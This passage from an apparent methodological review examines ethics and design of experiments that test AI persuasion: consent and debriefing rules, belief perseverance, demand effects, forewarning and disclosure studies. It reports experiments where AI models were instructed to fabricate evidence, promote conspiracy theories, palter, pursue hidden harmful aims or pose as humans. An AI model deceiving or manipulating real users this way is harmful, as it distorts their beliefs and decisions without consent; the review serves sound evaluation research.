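Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions "of which the psychologists are aware". If scientific or humane values justify delaying or withholding the information, psychologists must take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that their procedures have harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm.

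The APA's earlier rule was stricter. The 1982 version, which Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces, required the investigator to try to remove "any misconceptions that may have arisen", whether or not the investigator knew of them. The present rule covers only misconceptions the psychologist is aware of, so a psychologist who never asks what participants believe after the debriefing will rarely have to correct one. This is a poor incentive in a persuasion study, which sets out to produce the misconception.

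Covert field studies fall under a separate standard, 8.05. It lets psychologists skip consent if the research is unlikely to cause distress or harm and uses methods such as anonymous questionnaires or naturalistic observation, or if law or institutional regulations permit it. A chatbot that argues with bank customers does more than observe them, so a psychologist who wanted to test one secretly, as researchers did with AI-written arguments on Reddit, would have to rely on the exception for research that law or regulations permit.

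The APA is revising its ethics code. Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that 66 groups had commented on a first draft, and the programme for the August 2026 convention, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still described the revision as under way. The first draft, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), lists artificial intelligence among the areas it covers. The revised code would still bind only psychologists, chiefly APA members and those whose employer or licensing board has adopted it, so it would not bind most people who build and test AI models.

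### The US Common Rule

The Common Rule is the US regulation on research with human participants. It applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. A researcher who wants to deceive participants can comply with the rule in two ways.

Researchers can ask an ethics board to approve a consent form that leaves something out. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists the main conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, and the omission must not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. It must also be impracticable to do the research without the omission. Researchers should give participants further information afterwards where appropriate, so the rule does not require a debriefing in every case.

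"Minimal risk" means roughly the risk of everyday life. An evaluator therefore has to assure the board that talking to the model is no more dangerous than daily life before she has tested whether the model is dangerously manipulative. She can choose a harmless topic, but then she learns less about how the model behaves on harmful ones.

The other way is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which the 2017 revision of the rule introduced. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), guidance from a federal advisory committee, explains that a board's review would add little protection because the risk is low and participants have agreed in advance. In the wording adopted by the Social Security Administration, the exemption covers studies that deceive people about the nature or purposes of the research only if participants authorise the deception beforehand, after being told that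 they "will be unaware of or misled regarding" those matters.

Federal law provides for participants to consent to deception in advance. This gives researchers a practical reason to ask for that consent, provided that asking does not change their results. They have to tell participants that there will or may be deception, but not what it is.

Whether persuasion counts as benign is less obvious. MRDC's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, a copy of the rule from a US military medical research command, defines a benign intervention as brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. Its examples are playing online games, solving puzzles and dividing small sums of money. As with Cooper's condition on harm, a test with invented funds would probably qualify. A test in which a chatbot argues against a real vaccine might not, depending largely on whether the debriefing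 works.

The Common Rule generally does not cover an AI developer that tests its own model with its own money. The developer may follow the rule voluntarily, or because a university partner has to. Otherwise, the recruitment platform's conditions may be the only binding ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and affects experiments only indirectly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI practices that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if there is also significant harm, so a well-run experiment should fall outside it.

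Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. On a real bank's website, an AI presented as "Sam", a human adviser, would break this rule. The article does not require anyone to disclose what the AI is trying to achieve, so a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI need not disclose its aim regarding the Harbour Fund.

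The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which probably covers a chatbot that academics build for one experiment. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This second exemption covers most evaluations that companies run before release. It would probably cover a company that tested an unreleased model on paid volunteers in a simulated bank, but it would not cover one that tested the model on unsuspecting bank customers. The Act's preamble adds that exempt research should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards, so codes like the APA's remain relevant.

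So neither American nor European law forbids an AI developer from hiding a chatbot's aim from volunteers. Rules that explicitly permit deception rely on debriefing, especially in persuasion studies.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard tested debriefing in 1975, in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*. They showed participants 25 pairs of suicide notes, one real and one invented in each pair, and asked them to pick the real ones. The experimenter then gave them false scores, telling some that they had got 24 right, far above average, and others that they had got only 10. Afterwards the experimenter told them that the scores had been fixed in advance, regardless of their answers.

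The researchers then asked participants how many they thought they had really got right, and how well they would do in future. People given the high false score still gave higher estimates than people given the low one, even though they had just learned that the scores were meaningless. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives after the person learns that the evidence for it was false. In a second experiment, observers who had watched the whole session, including the debriefing, also kept believing that the "successful" participants were better at the task.

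The second experiment also compared two kinds of debriefing. Participants given outcome debriefing learned only that the scores were false. Those given process debriefing also learned how people come to believe false feedback, why the belief tends to survive a correction (belief perseverance), and how this might be happening to them. Outcome debriefing left much of the false belief in place, whereas process debriefing generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves.

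The likely reason is that people look for explanations of their scores. A student who hears that she got 24 right may recall that she has read a lot of poetry by unhappy people, and conclude that this made her good at recognizing despair. Even after the experimenter withdraws the score, her reading still seems like a reason to think she would be good at the task. If the experimenter also explains this process, she can see where that reason came from and discount it too.

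In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross found the same thing with beliefs about the world. Participants read two case histories suggesting either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Many kept the belief even after learning that the cases were invented. A further experiment suggested that working out why the relationship might hold helped the belief survive.

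Conversations with a chatbot seem well suited to producing such beliefs, because participants supply their own reasons as they talk. Telling participants that "the chatbot was instructed to promote Harbour" is outcome debriefing. Process debriefing would add that they have probably thought of their own reasons for liking Harbour, that these reasons may still seem convincing, and that they might not have thought of them without the chatbot's prompting.

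### Later evidence on debriefing

Process debriefing may not be the only kind of debriefing that works. In 2007 Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler repeated the basic experiment and found that participants also dropped the false belief if they learned that both the test and the scores were bogus. This makes sense, because someone who hears only that her score was false can still suppose that the test measures a real ability and that she has it.

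Research on misinformation supports the same conclusion. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed flammable materials in a closet, and a later one corrected this by stating that the closet had been empty. Participants still referred to the materials when they explained the fire, but they did so less if the correction included another cause, such as arson. People give up a false explanation more easily when they have another to replace it.

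Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies in 2020 and found that correcting misinformation did not entirely remove its effect, though the average remainder was small. But Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy followed up more than 1,500 people in 2023, a week after showing them fake news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. Belief in the stories had declined, and so had their small effects on what people planned to do about their health. Participants were also less likely to believe new fake stories. This is the most reassuring result for evaluators because the topic was realistic and the effects were measured after a delay.

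The online workers in Rahwan and colleagues' study spent only a few seconds on the debriefing page. That is barely enough time to read that a study involved deception, let alone a careful debriefing that explains belief perseverance.

Participants' views of being deceived are mostly favourable. Stephen Smith and Deborah Richardson surveyed 464 psychology students in 1983. Students who had been deceived in experiments said they enjoyed the experiments more and learned more from them than students who had not been deceived. A good debriefing seemed to remove the bad feelings of students who felt harmed. Larry Christensen concluded in a 1988 review, quoted by Hertwig and Ortmann, that participants "do not seem to mind being misled".

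Hertwig and Ortmann point out that Christensen's review left out his own research from a decade earlier, in which he concluded that people who knew they had been manipulated in one experiment would try to resist manipulation in the next. Both findings can be true, since people can be on guard without holding a grudge. Guardedness is the greater problem for someone testing persuasive AI.

Participants' satisfaction with a debriefing also does not show that it worked, because participants who still hold a false belief do not know it is false and so have no reason to complain. To find out whether the debriefing worked, researchers have to measure whether participants still hold the belief.

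### Corrections after a conversation with an AI

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that information in the study might not be accurate. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence.

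After an AI had argued for the theory, participants had a two-stage debriefing. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. They then talked to a second AI, whose task was to identify and rebut each false claim. It had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions.

In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the conversation raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The debriefing then lowered it by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. In the second experiment, with the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by about 12 points and then fell by 15.4, again ending below its starting level. The same reversal occurred in the fourth experiment, which used newer models. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals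 from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the AI argued for it, then fell to 10% after the debriefing.

This result is much stronger than the older research suggests it would be, and the design of the debriefing probably explains much of the difference. The second AI answered the particular claims the participant had heard and could offer another explanation for what had seemed suspicious. In the example, it told the participant that the trails in the sky are contrails, much as an arson report replaces the materials in the closet as the explanation for the fire.

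Still, participants gave their final rating immediately after the correction, so the result does not show that its effect lasts. They also knew by then that they had been misled and that the researchers wanted to correct this, which makes a demand effect likely. The fourth experiment offers a partial check, because people whom the AI had argued *out of* a conspiracy theory also had the corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low. The corrective AI was therefore not simply returning everyone to their original belief, though these participants may not have received the same written warning.

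The correction may also have left some effects in place. Arguing for one conspiracy theory increased belief in others that the conversation had not mentioned, and participants' trust in AI went up. Costello and colleagues measured these effects before the debriefing but not after it, so the debriefing may have corrected the belief under discussion without reversing them.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a different kind of repair, an interface called DISARM that labels an AI's manipulative tactics during the conversation and explains the aims they might serve. They had 488 people on Prolific ask an AI for advice on topics such as overwork or whether companies can be trusted. The AI had a hidden aim of steering them towards something harmful. Someone who asked about managing money, for instance, might be nudged towards high-risk decisions.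 About half of the participants used DISARM, and the rest saw an ordinary chat window.

People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those who saw the labels. The labels revealed tactics as well as aims, so we can't tell from this gap what disclosing the aim alone would do. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone to rate the advice, told them what the AI had been instructed to do, and asked for the ratings again. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

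| The advice... | Ordinary window: before the reveal | Ordinary window: after | Labels during the chat: before the reveal | Labels during the chat: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| could help | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| is something I plan to act on | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

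Learning that the source had been built to mislead them lowered participants' opinion of the advice only slightly. Those with the ordinary window still rated it close to the middle of the scale for accuracy and helpfulness. On every question, their ratings after the reveal were more favourable than those given before it by participants who had seen the labels. The differences are modest and Smith and colleagues did not test this comparison, but it suggests that an explanation at the end has less effect than a warning at the time.

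The researchers did not ask participants to rate the belief again after the debriefing, so nobody knows whether the 15-point shift disappeared. The suicide-note experiments suggest that people can decide an adviser was biased and still keep the opinion he gave them.

Participants also left with less trust in AI assistants in general. Those with the ordinary window rated assistants' honesty about their aims at 5.03 out of 7 before the study and 4.52 after the debriefing. Some caution may be good for them, but researchers had instructed the AI in the study to manipulate them, so its behavior is weak evidence about the assistants they use at home. Because these participants were recruited on Prolific, later evaluations may recruit some of them again.

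### What debriefing should restore

In the suicide-note experiments, a successful debriefing would return participants to the view of themselves they held before, because the scores were random and gave them no reason to change it. The goal is less clear in persuasion studies, because some of what the persuader says may be true.

Suppose the savings chatbot tells a participant that Harbour charges lower fees than its rivals, that fees add up over thirty years, and that Harbour's offer closes at midnight. The first two claims are true, but the deadline is invented. She moves 20 points towards Harbour. In the debriefing, researchers can tell her that the deadline was false and that the chatbot was promoting Harbour. But the debriefing should not return her to her old opinion, which she held before she knew about the fees. If she stays 12 points above where she started, researchers cannot tell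 from that number alone whether the reason is belief perseverance or good sense.

Conspiracy theories largely avoid this difficulty because most of them are false. Costello and colleagues checked the theories their participants had chosen and found that 91% were false and 2% were true, so a debriefing that leaves belief below its starting level looks like a success. If the topic had been a tax policy, a debriefing that left people six points more hostile to it than they were at the start would look like further persuasion.

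In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate arguments. Only about 6% of its claims for the conspiracy theories were then clearly false, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, the AI could mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s and leave the participant to draw a conclusion about the present. A debriefing that rebuts false claims would correct little in such a conversation. It would have to supply the missing context instead, and someone would have to decide what that context is.

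Evaluators could aim for one of three things. The first is to return participants to their original opinion, which is easy to measure but may require participants to disregard true information. The second is to bring them to the opinion that an accurate and balanced account would produce, which seems the best aim on factual questions. On questions of value, where there is no agreement on what counts as balanced, evaluators may have to settle for the third, which is to tell participants how they were influenced and let them make up their own minds. This respects participants' judgement, but it is also the plain correction that worked badly in 1975, unless the researchers explain how persuasion can persist after it has been revealed.

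Researchers can test the second target for factual topics. They could give a comparison group a balanced account of the funds without any chatbot, then check whether debriefed participants end up with similar opinions, both immediately and some weeks later. A quiz at the end of the debriefing, like the one Google DeepMind gives after its explanatory video, can show that participants understood the explanation, but not that they gave up the belief.

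Evaluators can also reduce the problem through their choice of topic. If Harbour is an invented fund, a participant who learns this has no opinion of it left to correct, though she may keep a general idea from the chatbot, such as that low fees matter more than anything else. Evaluators can even say at the start that the funds are fictional, so that inventing them deceives nobody. However, people may argue less seriously about imaginary savings than about their own, and effects are hardest to undo in tests on the real topics that worry regulators, such as elections and health.

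## Experiments on participants who know the purpose of a study

Evaluators who explain a study at the start have much less to correct at the end. In a test of the savings chatbot, they could tell participants that the chatbot will argue for the Harbour Fund and that the evaluators want to see how far it changes people's minds. Participants who know this may stop behaving naturally, which is the usual objection to telling them, but that doesn't establish whether the test will overstate or understate the chatbot's persuasiveness.

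Participants who want to help the researchers may exaggerate how much they changed their minds (a demand effect), while participants forewarned of a persuasion attempt may resist it. Theory does not settle which reaction is stronger, and researchers have mostly measured them in separate experiments.

### Participants who want to help

In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects". They pick up clues from the recruitment notice, the materials and the experimenter's manner, work out what the researcher hopes to find, and act to confirm it. If he was right, almost any positive result could be an artefact of participants trying to help.

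Many researchers responded by hiding their purpose. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) gives the example of a study of racial attitudes in which researchers told participants that it was about "people and places in the news". But until recently, few researchers had checked how large demand effects were.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured how much participants change their behavior to suit researchers by deliberately encouraging them to do so. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, who each did one of eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or investing in a risky project. In the investment task, some participants read a weak hint that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to invest more than they normally would. Others read a stronger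 request, which said they would "do us a favor" by investing more. For each wording, a matching group read the opposite message.

The weak hints had little effect. The groups nudged upwards and downwards differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), and in most tasks the difference could have been chance. When the researchers asked for a favour, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations and reached 1.06 in one task. In another experiment, participants did the same task twice, and the researchers asked for the favour only the second time. About 65% did as the researchers asked, 30% did not change their behaviour, and 5% did the opposite.

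Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some of them the hypothesis. In one experiment, participants chose between news items from sources such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some first read that the researchers expected people to prefer sources friendly to their own party, and others read the opposite prediction. Neither statement made people more likely to confirm the hypothesis they had read, and the other experiments showed the same result on average.

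The researchers then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. One of these experiments tested whether people are less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if that country is a democracy. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect of democracy by 14 percentage points. In samples from a commercial survey company, the bonus made no detectable difference in any experiment.

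*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) supports the same conclusion with data from 2,254 people on Prolific, who divided money, judged a moral dilemma or went through an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. When participants were told the hypothesis, their beliefs about the study's purpose changed, but their behavior and reported attitudes did not.

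In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Nicholas Coles and colleagues pooled 252 results from 52 studies that varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, participants shifted towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 towards the hypothesis to a shift of 0.46 away from it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with this spread, telling participants the hypothesis shifts them away from it in about a quarter of cases.

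### Why these studies disagree

Part of the answer is how strongly researchers signal the result they want. Telling participants what result is expected is a weaker signal than asking for it as a favour, which is presumably weaker than paying for it. Researchers in ordinary studies do none of these things, so de Quidt and colleagues regard even the weak hints in their own experiments as stronger than the clues participants normally get.

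Some kinds of help are also harder to give than others. Participants can easily give more money when a researcher asks them to. But in most of the political science experiments, the hypothesis was about a difference between two versions of a text, and each participant saw only one. To help, a participant would have had to work out which version she had, imagine the other, and adjust her answer accordingly.

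A persuasion test is more like the request to give more money. A participant who knows that the chatbot is arguing for Harbour, and who wants to help the researchers show that it works, can do so by rating Harbour higher, even if she doesn't know that another group read a leaflet. The absence of demand effects in survey experiments is therefore weaker evidence that persuasion tests are free of them than it seems.

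Inattention probably explains some of the null results too. When Mummolo and Peterson asked participants to pick the hypothesis from a list, about a third of those who had received no hint got it right. Stating the hypothesis explicitly raised this share by only 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey, though participants had read the statement minutes earlier. The political scientist Gaurav Sood also attributes the null results to inattention, according to *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019). This explanation is an awkward defence of open tests, because a participant who skips the sentence about the chatbot's aim will not try to please anyone but also does not know the aim, so the test is not really open for her.

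Mummolo and Peterson also considered participants who work out the hypothesis on their own. Those who had guessed correctly in one experiment showed an effect about six percentage points larger in the next, though this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it would inflate a typical result from about 18 points to 21. When the researchers subtracted three points from each of 40 estimates from earlier studies, only two lost their statistical significance. Few political scientists need to worry about a three-point bias, but it might matter to an evaluator comparing two versions of a chatbot.

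Persuasion tests also give participants an unusually clear clue to the study's purpose, because researchers ask the same question before and after the conversation. Scott Clifford and colleagues compared this design with others in 2021 and recommended using it whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their recommendation is based on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

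The newest review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the likely impact of these effects is limited and that good design normally deals with it. In economics, good design often includes paying people according to their choices, so that helping the researcher costs them money. By contrast, participants lose nothing by moving a slider from 50 to 70 to say that Harbour is a good fund. Evaluators could get the same protection by letting participants put some of their actual payment into a fund.

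It is also unclear what participants would think the researchers want. A participant who hears that a company is testing its chatbot may think the company wants it to succeed. If she hears that the study is a safety test for dangerous manipulation, she may think the researchers want the chatbot to fail, and help them by not changing her mind. In that case, the demand effect makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

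### What a warning does

Participants learn what the researcher expects in studies of demand effects, and what the persuader intends in studies of forewarning. In an open test of a chatbot, they usually learn both. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled several decades of experiments in which researchers warned people of a message that would contradict their opinions. Some researchers measured opinions between the warning and the message, and others measured them after the message. The table gives the average difference between warned and unwarned people in standard deviations. A plus sign means that warned people were closer to the persuader's position, and a minus sign means that they were further from it.

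| When researchers measured opinions | Studies | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 20 | +0.37 |
| Before the message, from an expert | 12 | +0.71 |
| Before the message, from a peer | 3 | −0.04 |
| After learning that the message was cancelled | 7 | +0.08 |
| After the message | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message, on a topic that affected participants soon | 6 | −0.92 |
| After the message, on a topic of less concern | 6 | −0.01 |

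Wood and Quinn favour an explanation for this surprising early agreement that William McGuire and Susan Millman proposed in 1965. On this account, people who expect to lose an argument feel gullible, and they can avoid the feeling by moving towards the speaker's position before she speaks. This fits the findings that people moved furthest when they expected an expert, and that the movement largely disappeared once they heard that the message would not come. Warnings that named the topic but not the speaker's position had no clear effect in the three studies that used them.

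Telling participants the aim of a study can change their ratings before the chat begins, so it matters when the evaluator takes the first measurement. Suppose a participant rates Harbour at 50 out of 100. The evaluator tells her that an expert chatbot will argue for Harbour, and her rating rises to 58 before the chat begins. After the chat it is 62. The measured change is 12 points if the first rating was taken before the disclosure, but only 4 if it was taken afterwards. The evaluator should take the first rating before disclosing the aim, or compare final ratings with those of a separate group that never heard about the chatbot.

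After receiving the message, warned participants were less persuaded than unwarned ones in 16 of the 17 studies. In 1977 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran two experiments that suggest why. They told participants which position an expert would defend, then gave them a few minutes to write down their thoughts before the message. Participants used the time to think of arguments against that position. By Wood and Quinn's calculation, these participants ended up about three quarters of a standard deviation further from the expert's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

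Other experiments support the idea that resistance comes from arguing back. In three of them, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the resistance disappeared. Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations, about as much as warnings that mentioned only the topic and position (0.42). This is evidence against the main rival explanation, that people resent any threat to their freedom to decide, because that explanation predicts the most resistance when the intent to persuade is announced. Since the two kinds of warning had similar effects, an evaluator who says that the chatbot will promote one of three funds, but not which, should expect about as much resistance as one who names the fund.

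Resistance depends heavily on how much people care about the outcome. Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, gave students a message that concerned them directly or indirectly, and warned half of them that it was meant to persuade. The warning produced more counterarguments and fewer favourable thoughts when the message concerned the students directly. Wood and Quinn estimated that the warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations among these students and 0.17 among the others. In similar experiments, researchers varied how much the message concerned students by telling them that a new exam requirement or another university policy would start either soon or only after several years.

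The average of 0.92 for topics of immediate concern is uncertain. The six studies range from 0.17 to 2.70, the two largest figures come from one research team and a total of 60 participants, and one study found more resistance on the topic of less concern. Still, the studies fairly consistently found more resistance on topics of greater concern, which creates a problem for evaluators. An open test with an invented savings fund will probably produce little resistance, because participants have nothing to lose. An open test about their own pensions or medical treatment could produce a great deal, and these topics are closer to the high-stakes settings that concern regulators.

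The timing of the disclosure could also matter. In three studies, participants filled in a short questionnaire after the warning and received the message five to ten minutes later. On average, the warning then had almost no effect, though one of the three studies still found strong resistance. Many online studies similarly place several pages of background questions between the consent form and the conversation. Disclosing the aim in the consent form may therefore distort the result much less than repeating it above the chat window. However, this may be because participants have stopped thinking about the aim by the time the conversation starts, which would undermine the purpose of telling them.

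Warnings can reduce persuasion without stopping it. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, people who knew that a message was meant to persuade them were 0.54 standard deviations less persuaded than people who did not. They still moved 0.85 standard deviations further than people who received no message. Together, these figures suggest that the warning removed about two fifths of the effect, though this is a rough calculation from groups of 31 people.

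None of these experiments involved a conversation, and all of them used messages that contradicted what participants already believed. Someone who has never heard of Harbour, by contrast, has no opinion to defend. Unlike a printed speech, a chatbot can also answer the counterarguments that a warned person has prepared. Experiments with AI persuaders are needed to show whether participants resist them to the same degree.

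### An invented example with both effects

For the savings chatbot, the result of an open test can be written as a sum:

**M = H + D − R**

M is the effect the evaluator measures by comparing the chatbot with a leaflet. H is the effect the chatbot would have with a hidden aim, on people who are not trying to please anyone. D is the demand effect, which can be negative if participants think the researchers want the chatbot to fail. R is the resistance that the forewarning causes. All the numbers in this example are invented and are in points on a 100-point scale.

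| Topic of the test | H | D | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented fund | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Participants' own pensions | 12 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Participants' emergency savings | 12 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in all three tests, but the open test overstates its effect with the invented fund and understates it with the pensions. The result for the emergency savings is correct only because two errors happen to cancel. An evaluator who sees only M cannot tell whether the result is too high, too low or correct.

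Published averages give a rough idea of how large these effects might be. If ratings of Harbour had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average demand effect found by Coles and colleagues would be about 5 points. The average resistance in Wood and Quinn's studies would be about 10 points, and about 23 points on topics of immediate concern. An open test therefore probably understates persuasion on topics people care about, and may overstate it on other topics. But these averages come from different experiments with different messages, and 23 points is almost twice the chatbot's effect in the example, so subtracting them from a real result would be a mistake.

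### Bounds from opposite instructions

Evaluators can put bounds on how much participants' wish to please the researchers changes their answers. De Quidt and colleagues propose randomly assigning participants to one of two instructions that push their answers in opposite directions. The method assumes that each instruction pushes at least as hard as any clues participants had already picked up about what the researchers want. If so, the answer they would give without any wish to please lies between the answers under the two instructions.

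In the invented pension test, for example, some participants in each group would read that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to move further towards Harbour than they normally would. Others would read that the researchers expect them to move less far. The figures are the average movement in points.

| Instruction | After the chatbot | After the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 4 |
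| Researchers expect more movement | 14 | 5 |
| Researchers expect less movement | 10 | 3 |

The ordinary estimate is 13 − 4 = 9 points. For the lower bound, the evaluator assumes that demand inflated the chatbot's advantage as much as possible. He subtracts the result of the leaflet group that expected more movement from that of the chatbot group that expected less, which gives 10 − 5 = 5 points. For the upper bound he does the reverse, which gives 14 − 3 = 11 points. The effect without demand lies between 5 and 11 points. If the chatbot's effect came entirely from politeness, the lower bound would be zero or below.

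The bounds can be quite tight. De Quidt and colleagues used the method to study how much more effort people put into pressing buttons when they are paid for it. With the weak hints, the effect of pay was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With the requests for a favour, it was between 0.23 and 1.21, a much wider range that still excludes zero.

De Quidt and colleagues can tell one group that they expect more movement and another that they expect less without lying to either. Each instruction states what they expect from "participants who are shown these instructions", and they do expect people who read the upward instruction to go up and people who read the downward one to go down. The method is one of the best tools for avoiding deception, but it works only if participants believe what they are told. If deception in earlier studies has taught them to second-guess researchers, they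 may ignore the instruction, and the bounds then fail.

The bounds do not correct for resistance. In the example, H is 12 points, which lies outside the range of 5 to 11. Everyone who talked to the chatbot knew its aim, whichever instruction they read, so resistance lowered both results by the same 5 points. The method recovers H − R, or 7 points, which is the true effect of the chatbot on people who know what it is trying to do. Unlike demand, resistance involves no misreporting, because a participant who argues back and keeps her opinion really was harder to persuade.

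Another difficulty with using the method for persuasion is that it assumes the instruction changes only participants' wish to please, not what they would otherwise have done. This is plausible when the task is sharing money. But telling participants "we expect you to move towards Harbour" is close to a second forewarning, and might make them resist more. Only about 5% of participants defied the researchers in the money tasks, where complying didn't threaten anyone's pride. The share could well be higher when complying means admitting that a chatbot has changed one's mind. An evaluator should check in a pilot that the upward instruction moves people up.

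To estimate R, researchers have to vary the disclosure itself, which means withholding the chatbot's aim from at least one group.

### Rankings and thresholds

An evaluator who only wants to compare models may not need to know their exact effects when the study's purpose is hidden. Suppose the true effects of three models under those conditions are 12, 9 and 4 points. If telling participants the purpose lowers each effect by 3 points, the open test gives 9, 6 and 1, with the same order and the same gaps. De Quidt and colleagues similarly point out that demand effects cancel out of a comparison if they are equal on both sides.

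If telling participants the study's purpose instead halves every effect, the results are 6, 4.5 and 2. The order is again unchanged, but the gaps are half as large, so the developer needs about four times as many participants to detect them with the same confidence.

Bias matters more when the developer needs to measure absolute levels of persuasion. If the developer adds safeguards to any model that moves people by 10 points or more, the most persuasive of these models reaches that threshold in a hidden test but falls below it in either open test. The developer therefore needs an estimate of the bias, or a threshold that was set using open tests.

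Participants who know the purpose of a study could also distort the ranking of similarly persuasive models. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports what a researcher trying to bias the results could achieve by asking one group for higher responses and the other for lower ones. Among laboratory participants and workers from Prolific and Mechanical Turk, this never removed or reversed a real difference, but in the larger online samples it could create a difference where none existed. Evaluators comparing two models that may be equally persuasive should therefore give both groups identical instructions and keep participants from knowing which model is new.

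The more serious problem arises when telling participants the aim affects the models differently. Suppose the model that scores 12 points gets most of its effect by posing as a neutral adviser, while the model that scores 9 relies on accurate comparisons of fees. Disclosure might lower the first model's score by 7 points and the second's by only 2. The models would then score 5 and 7, and the more manipulative one would appear less persuasive.

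It is unclear how often this would happen. Wood and Quinn found no sign that a warning's effect depended on the strength of a message's arguments, which suggests that the bias may be similar for models that differ mainly in argument quality. But they had only 17 studies, and argument quality is not the same as concealment. A developer comparing two versions of the same model with similar tactics can probably trust how an open test ranks them, but probably not if the transcripts show that one version pretends to be neutral much more often than the other.

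## Experiments that vary what people are told about an AI persuader

Researchers can measure resistance directly by giving everyone the same AI persuader and randomly varying what they tell people about it. Most of these experiments test whether labels and warnings would protect the public. Evaluators can also use the results, because a warning that protects voters from a chatbot also lowers the chatbot's score in a test that tells participants the truth about it.

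### Disclosing that the persuader is an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a short argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label were 0.1 points more persuasive than unlabelled ones and 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few can have overlooked it.

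In conversations, too, it made almost no difference whether people were told the persuader was a human or an AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The experiment had 5,198 participants in four groups. In one group the chatbot identified itself as a human, and in another as an AI. On average, the conversations moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with a video on an unrelated topic. The effects of the two identities differed by 0.00 points immediately afterwards and 0.02 points five weeks later.

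Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and the rest that they were talking to an "expert". In both cases GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held, and it reduced belief about equally under either description. But the deception was only partly convincing. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI.

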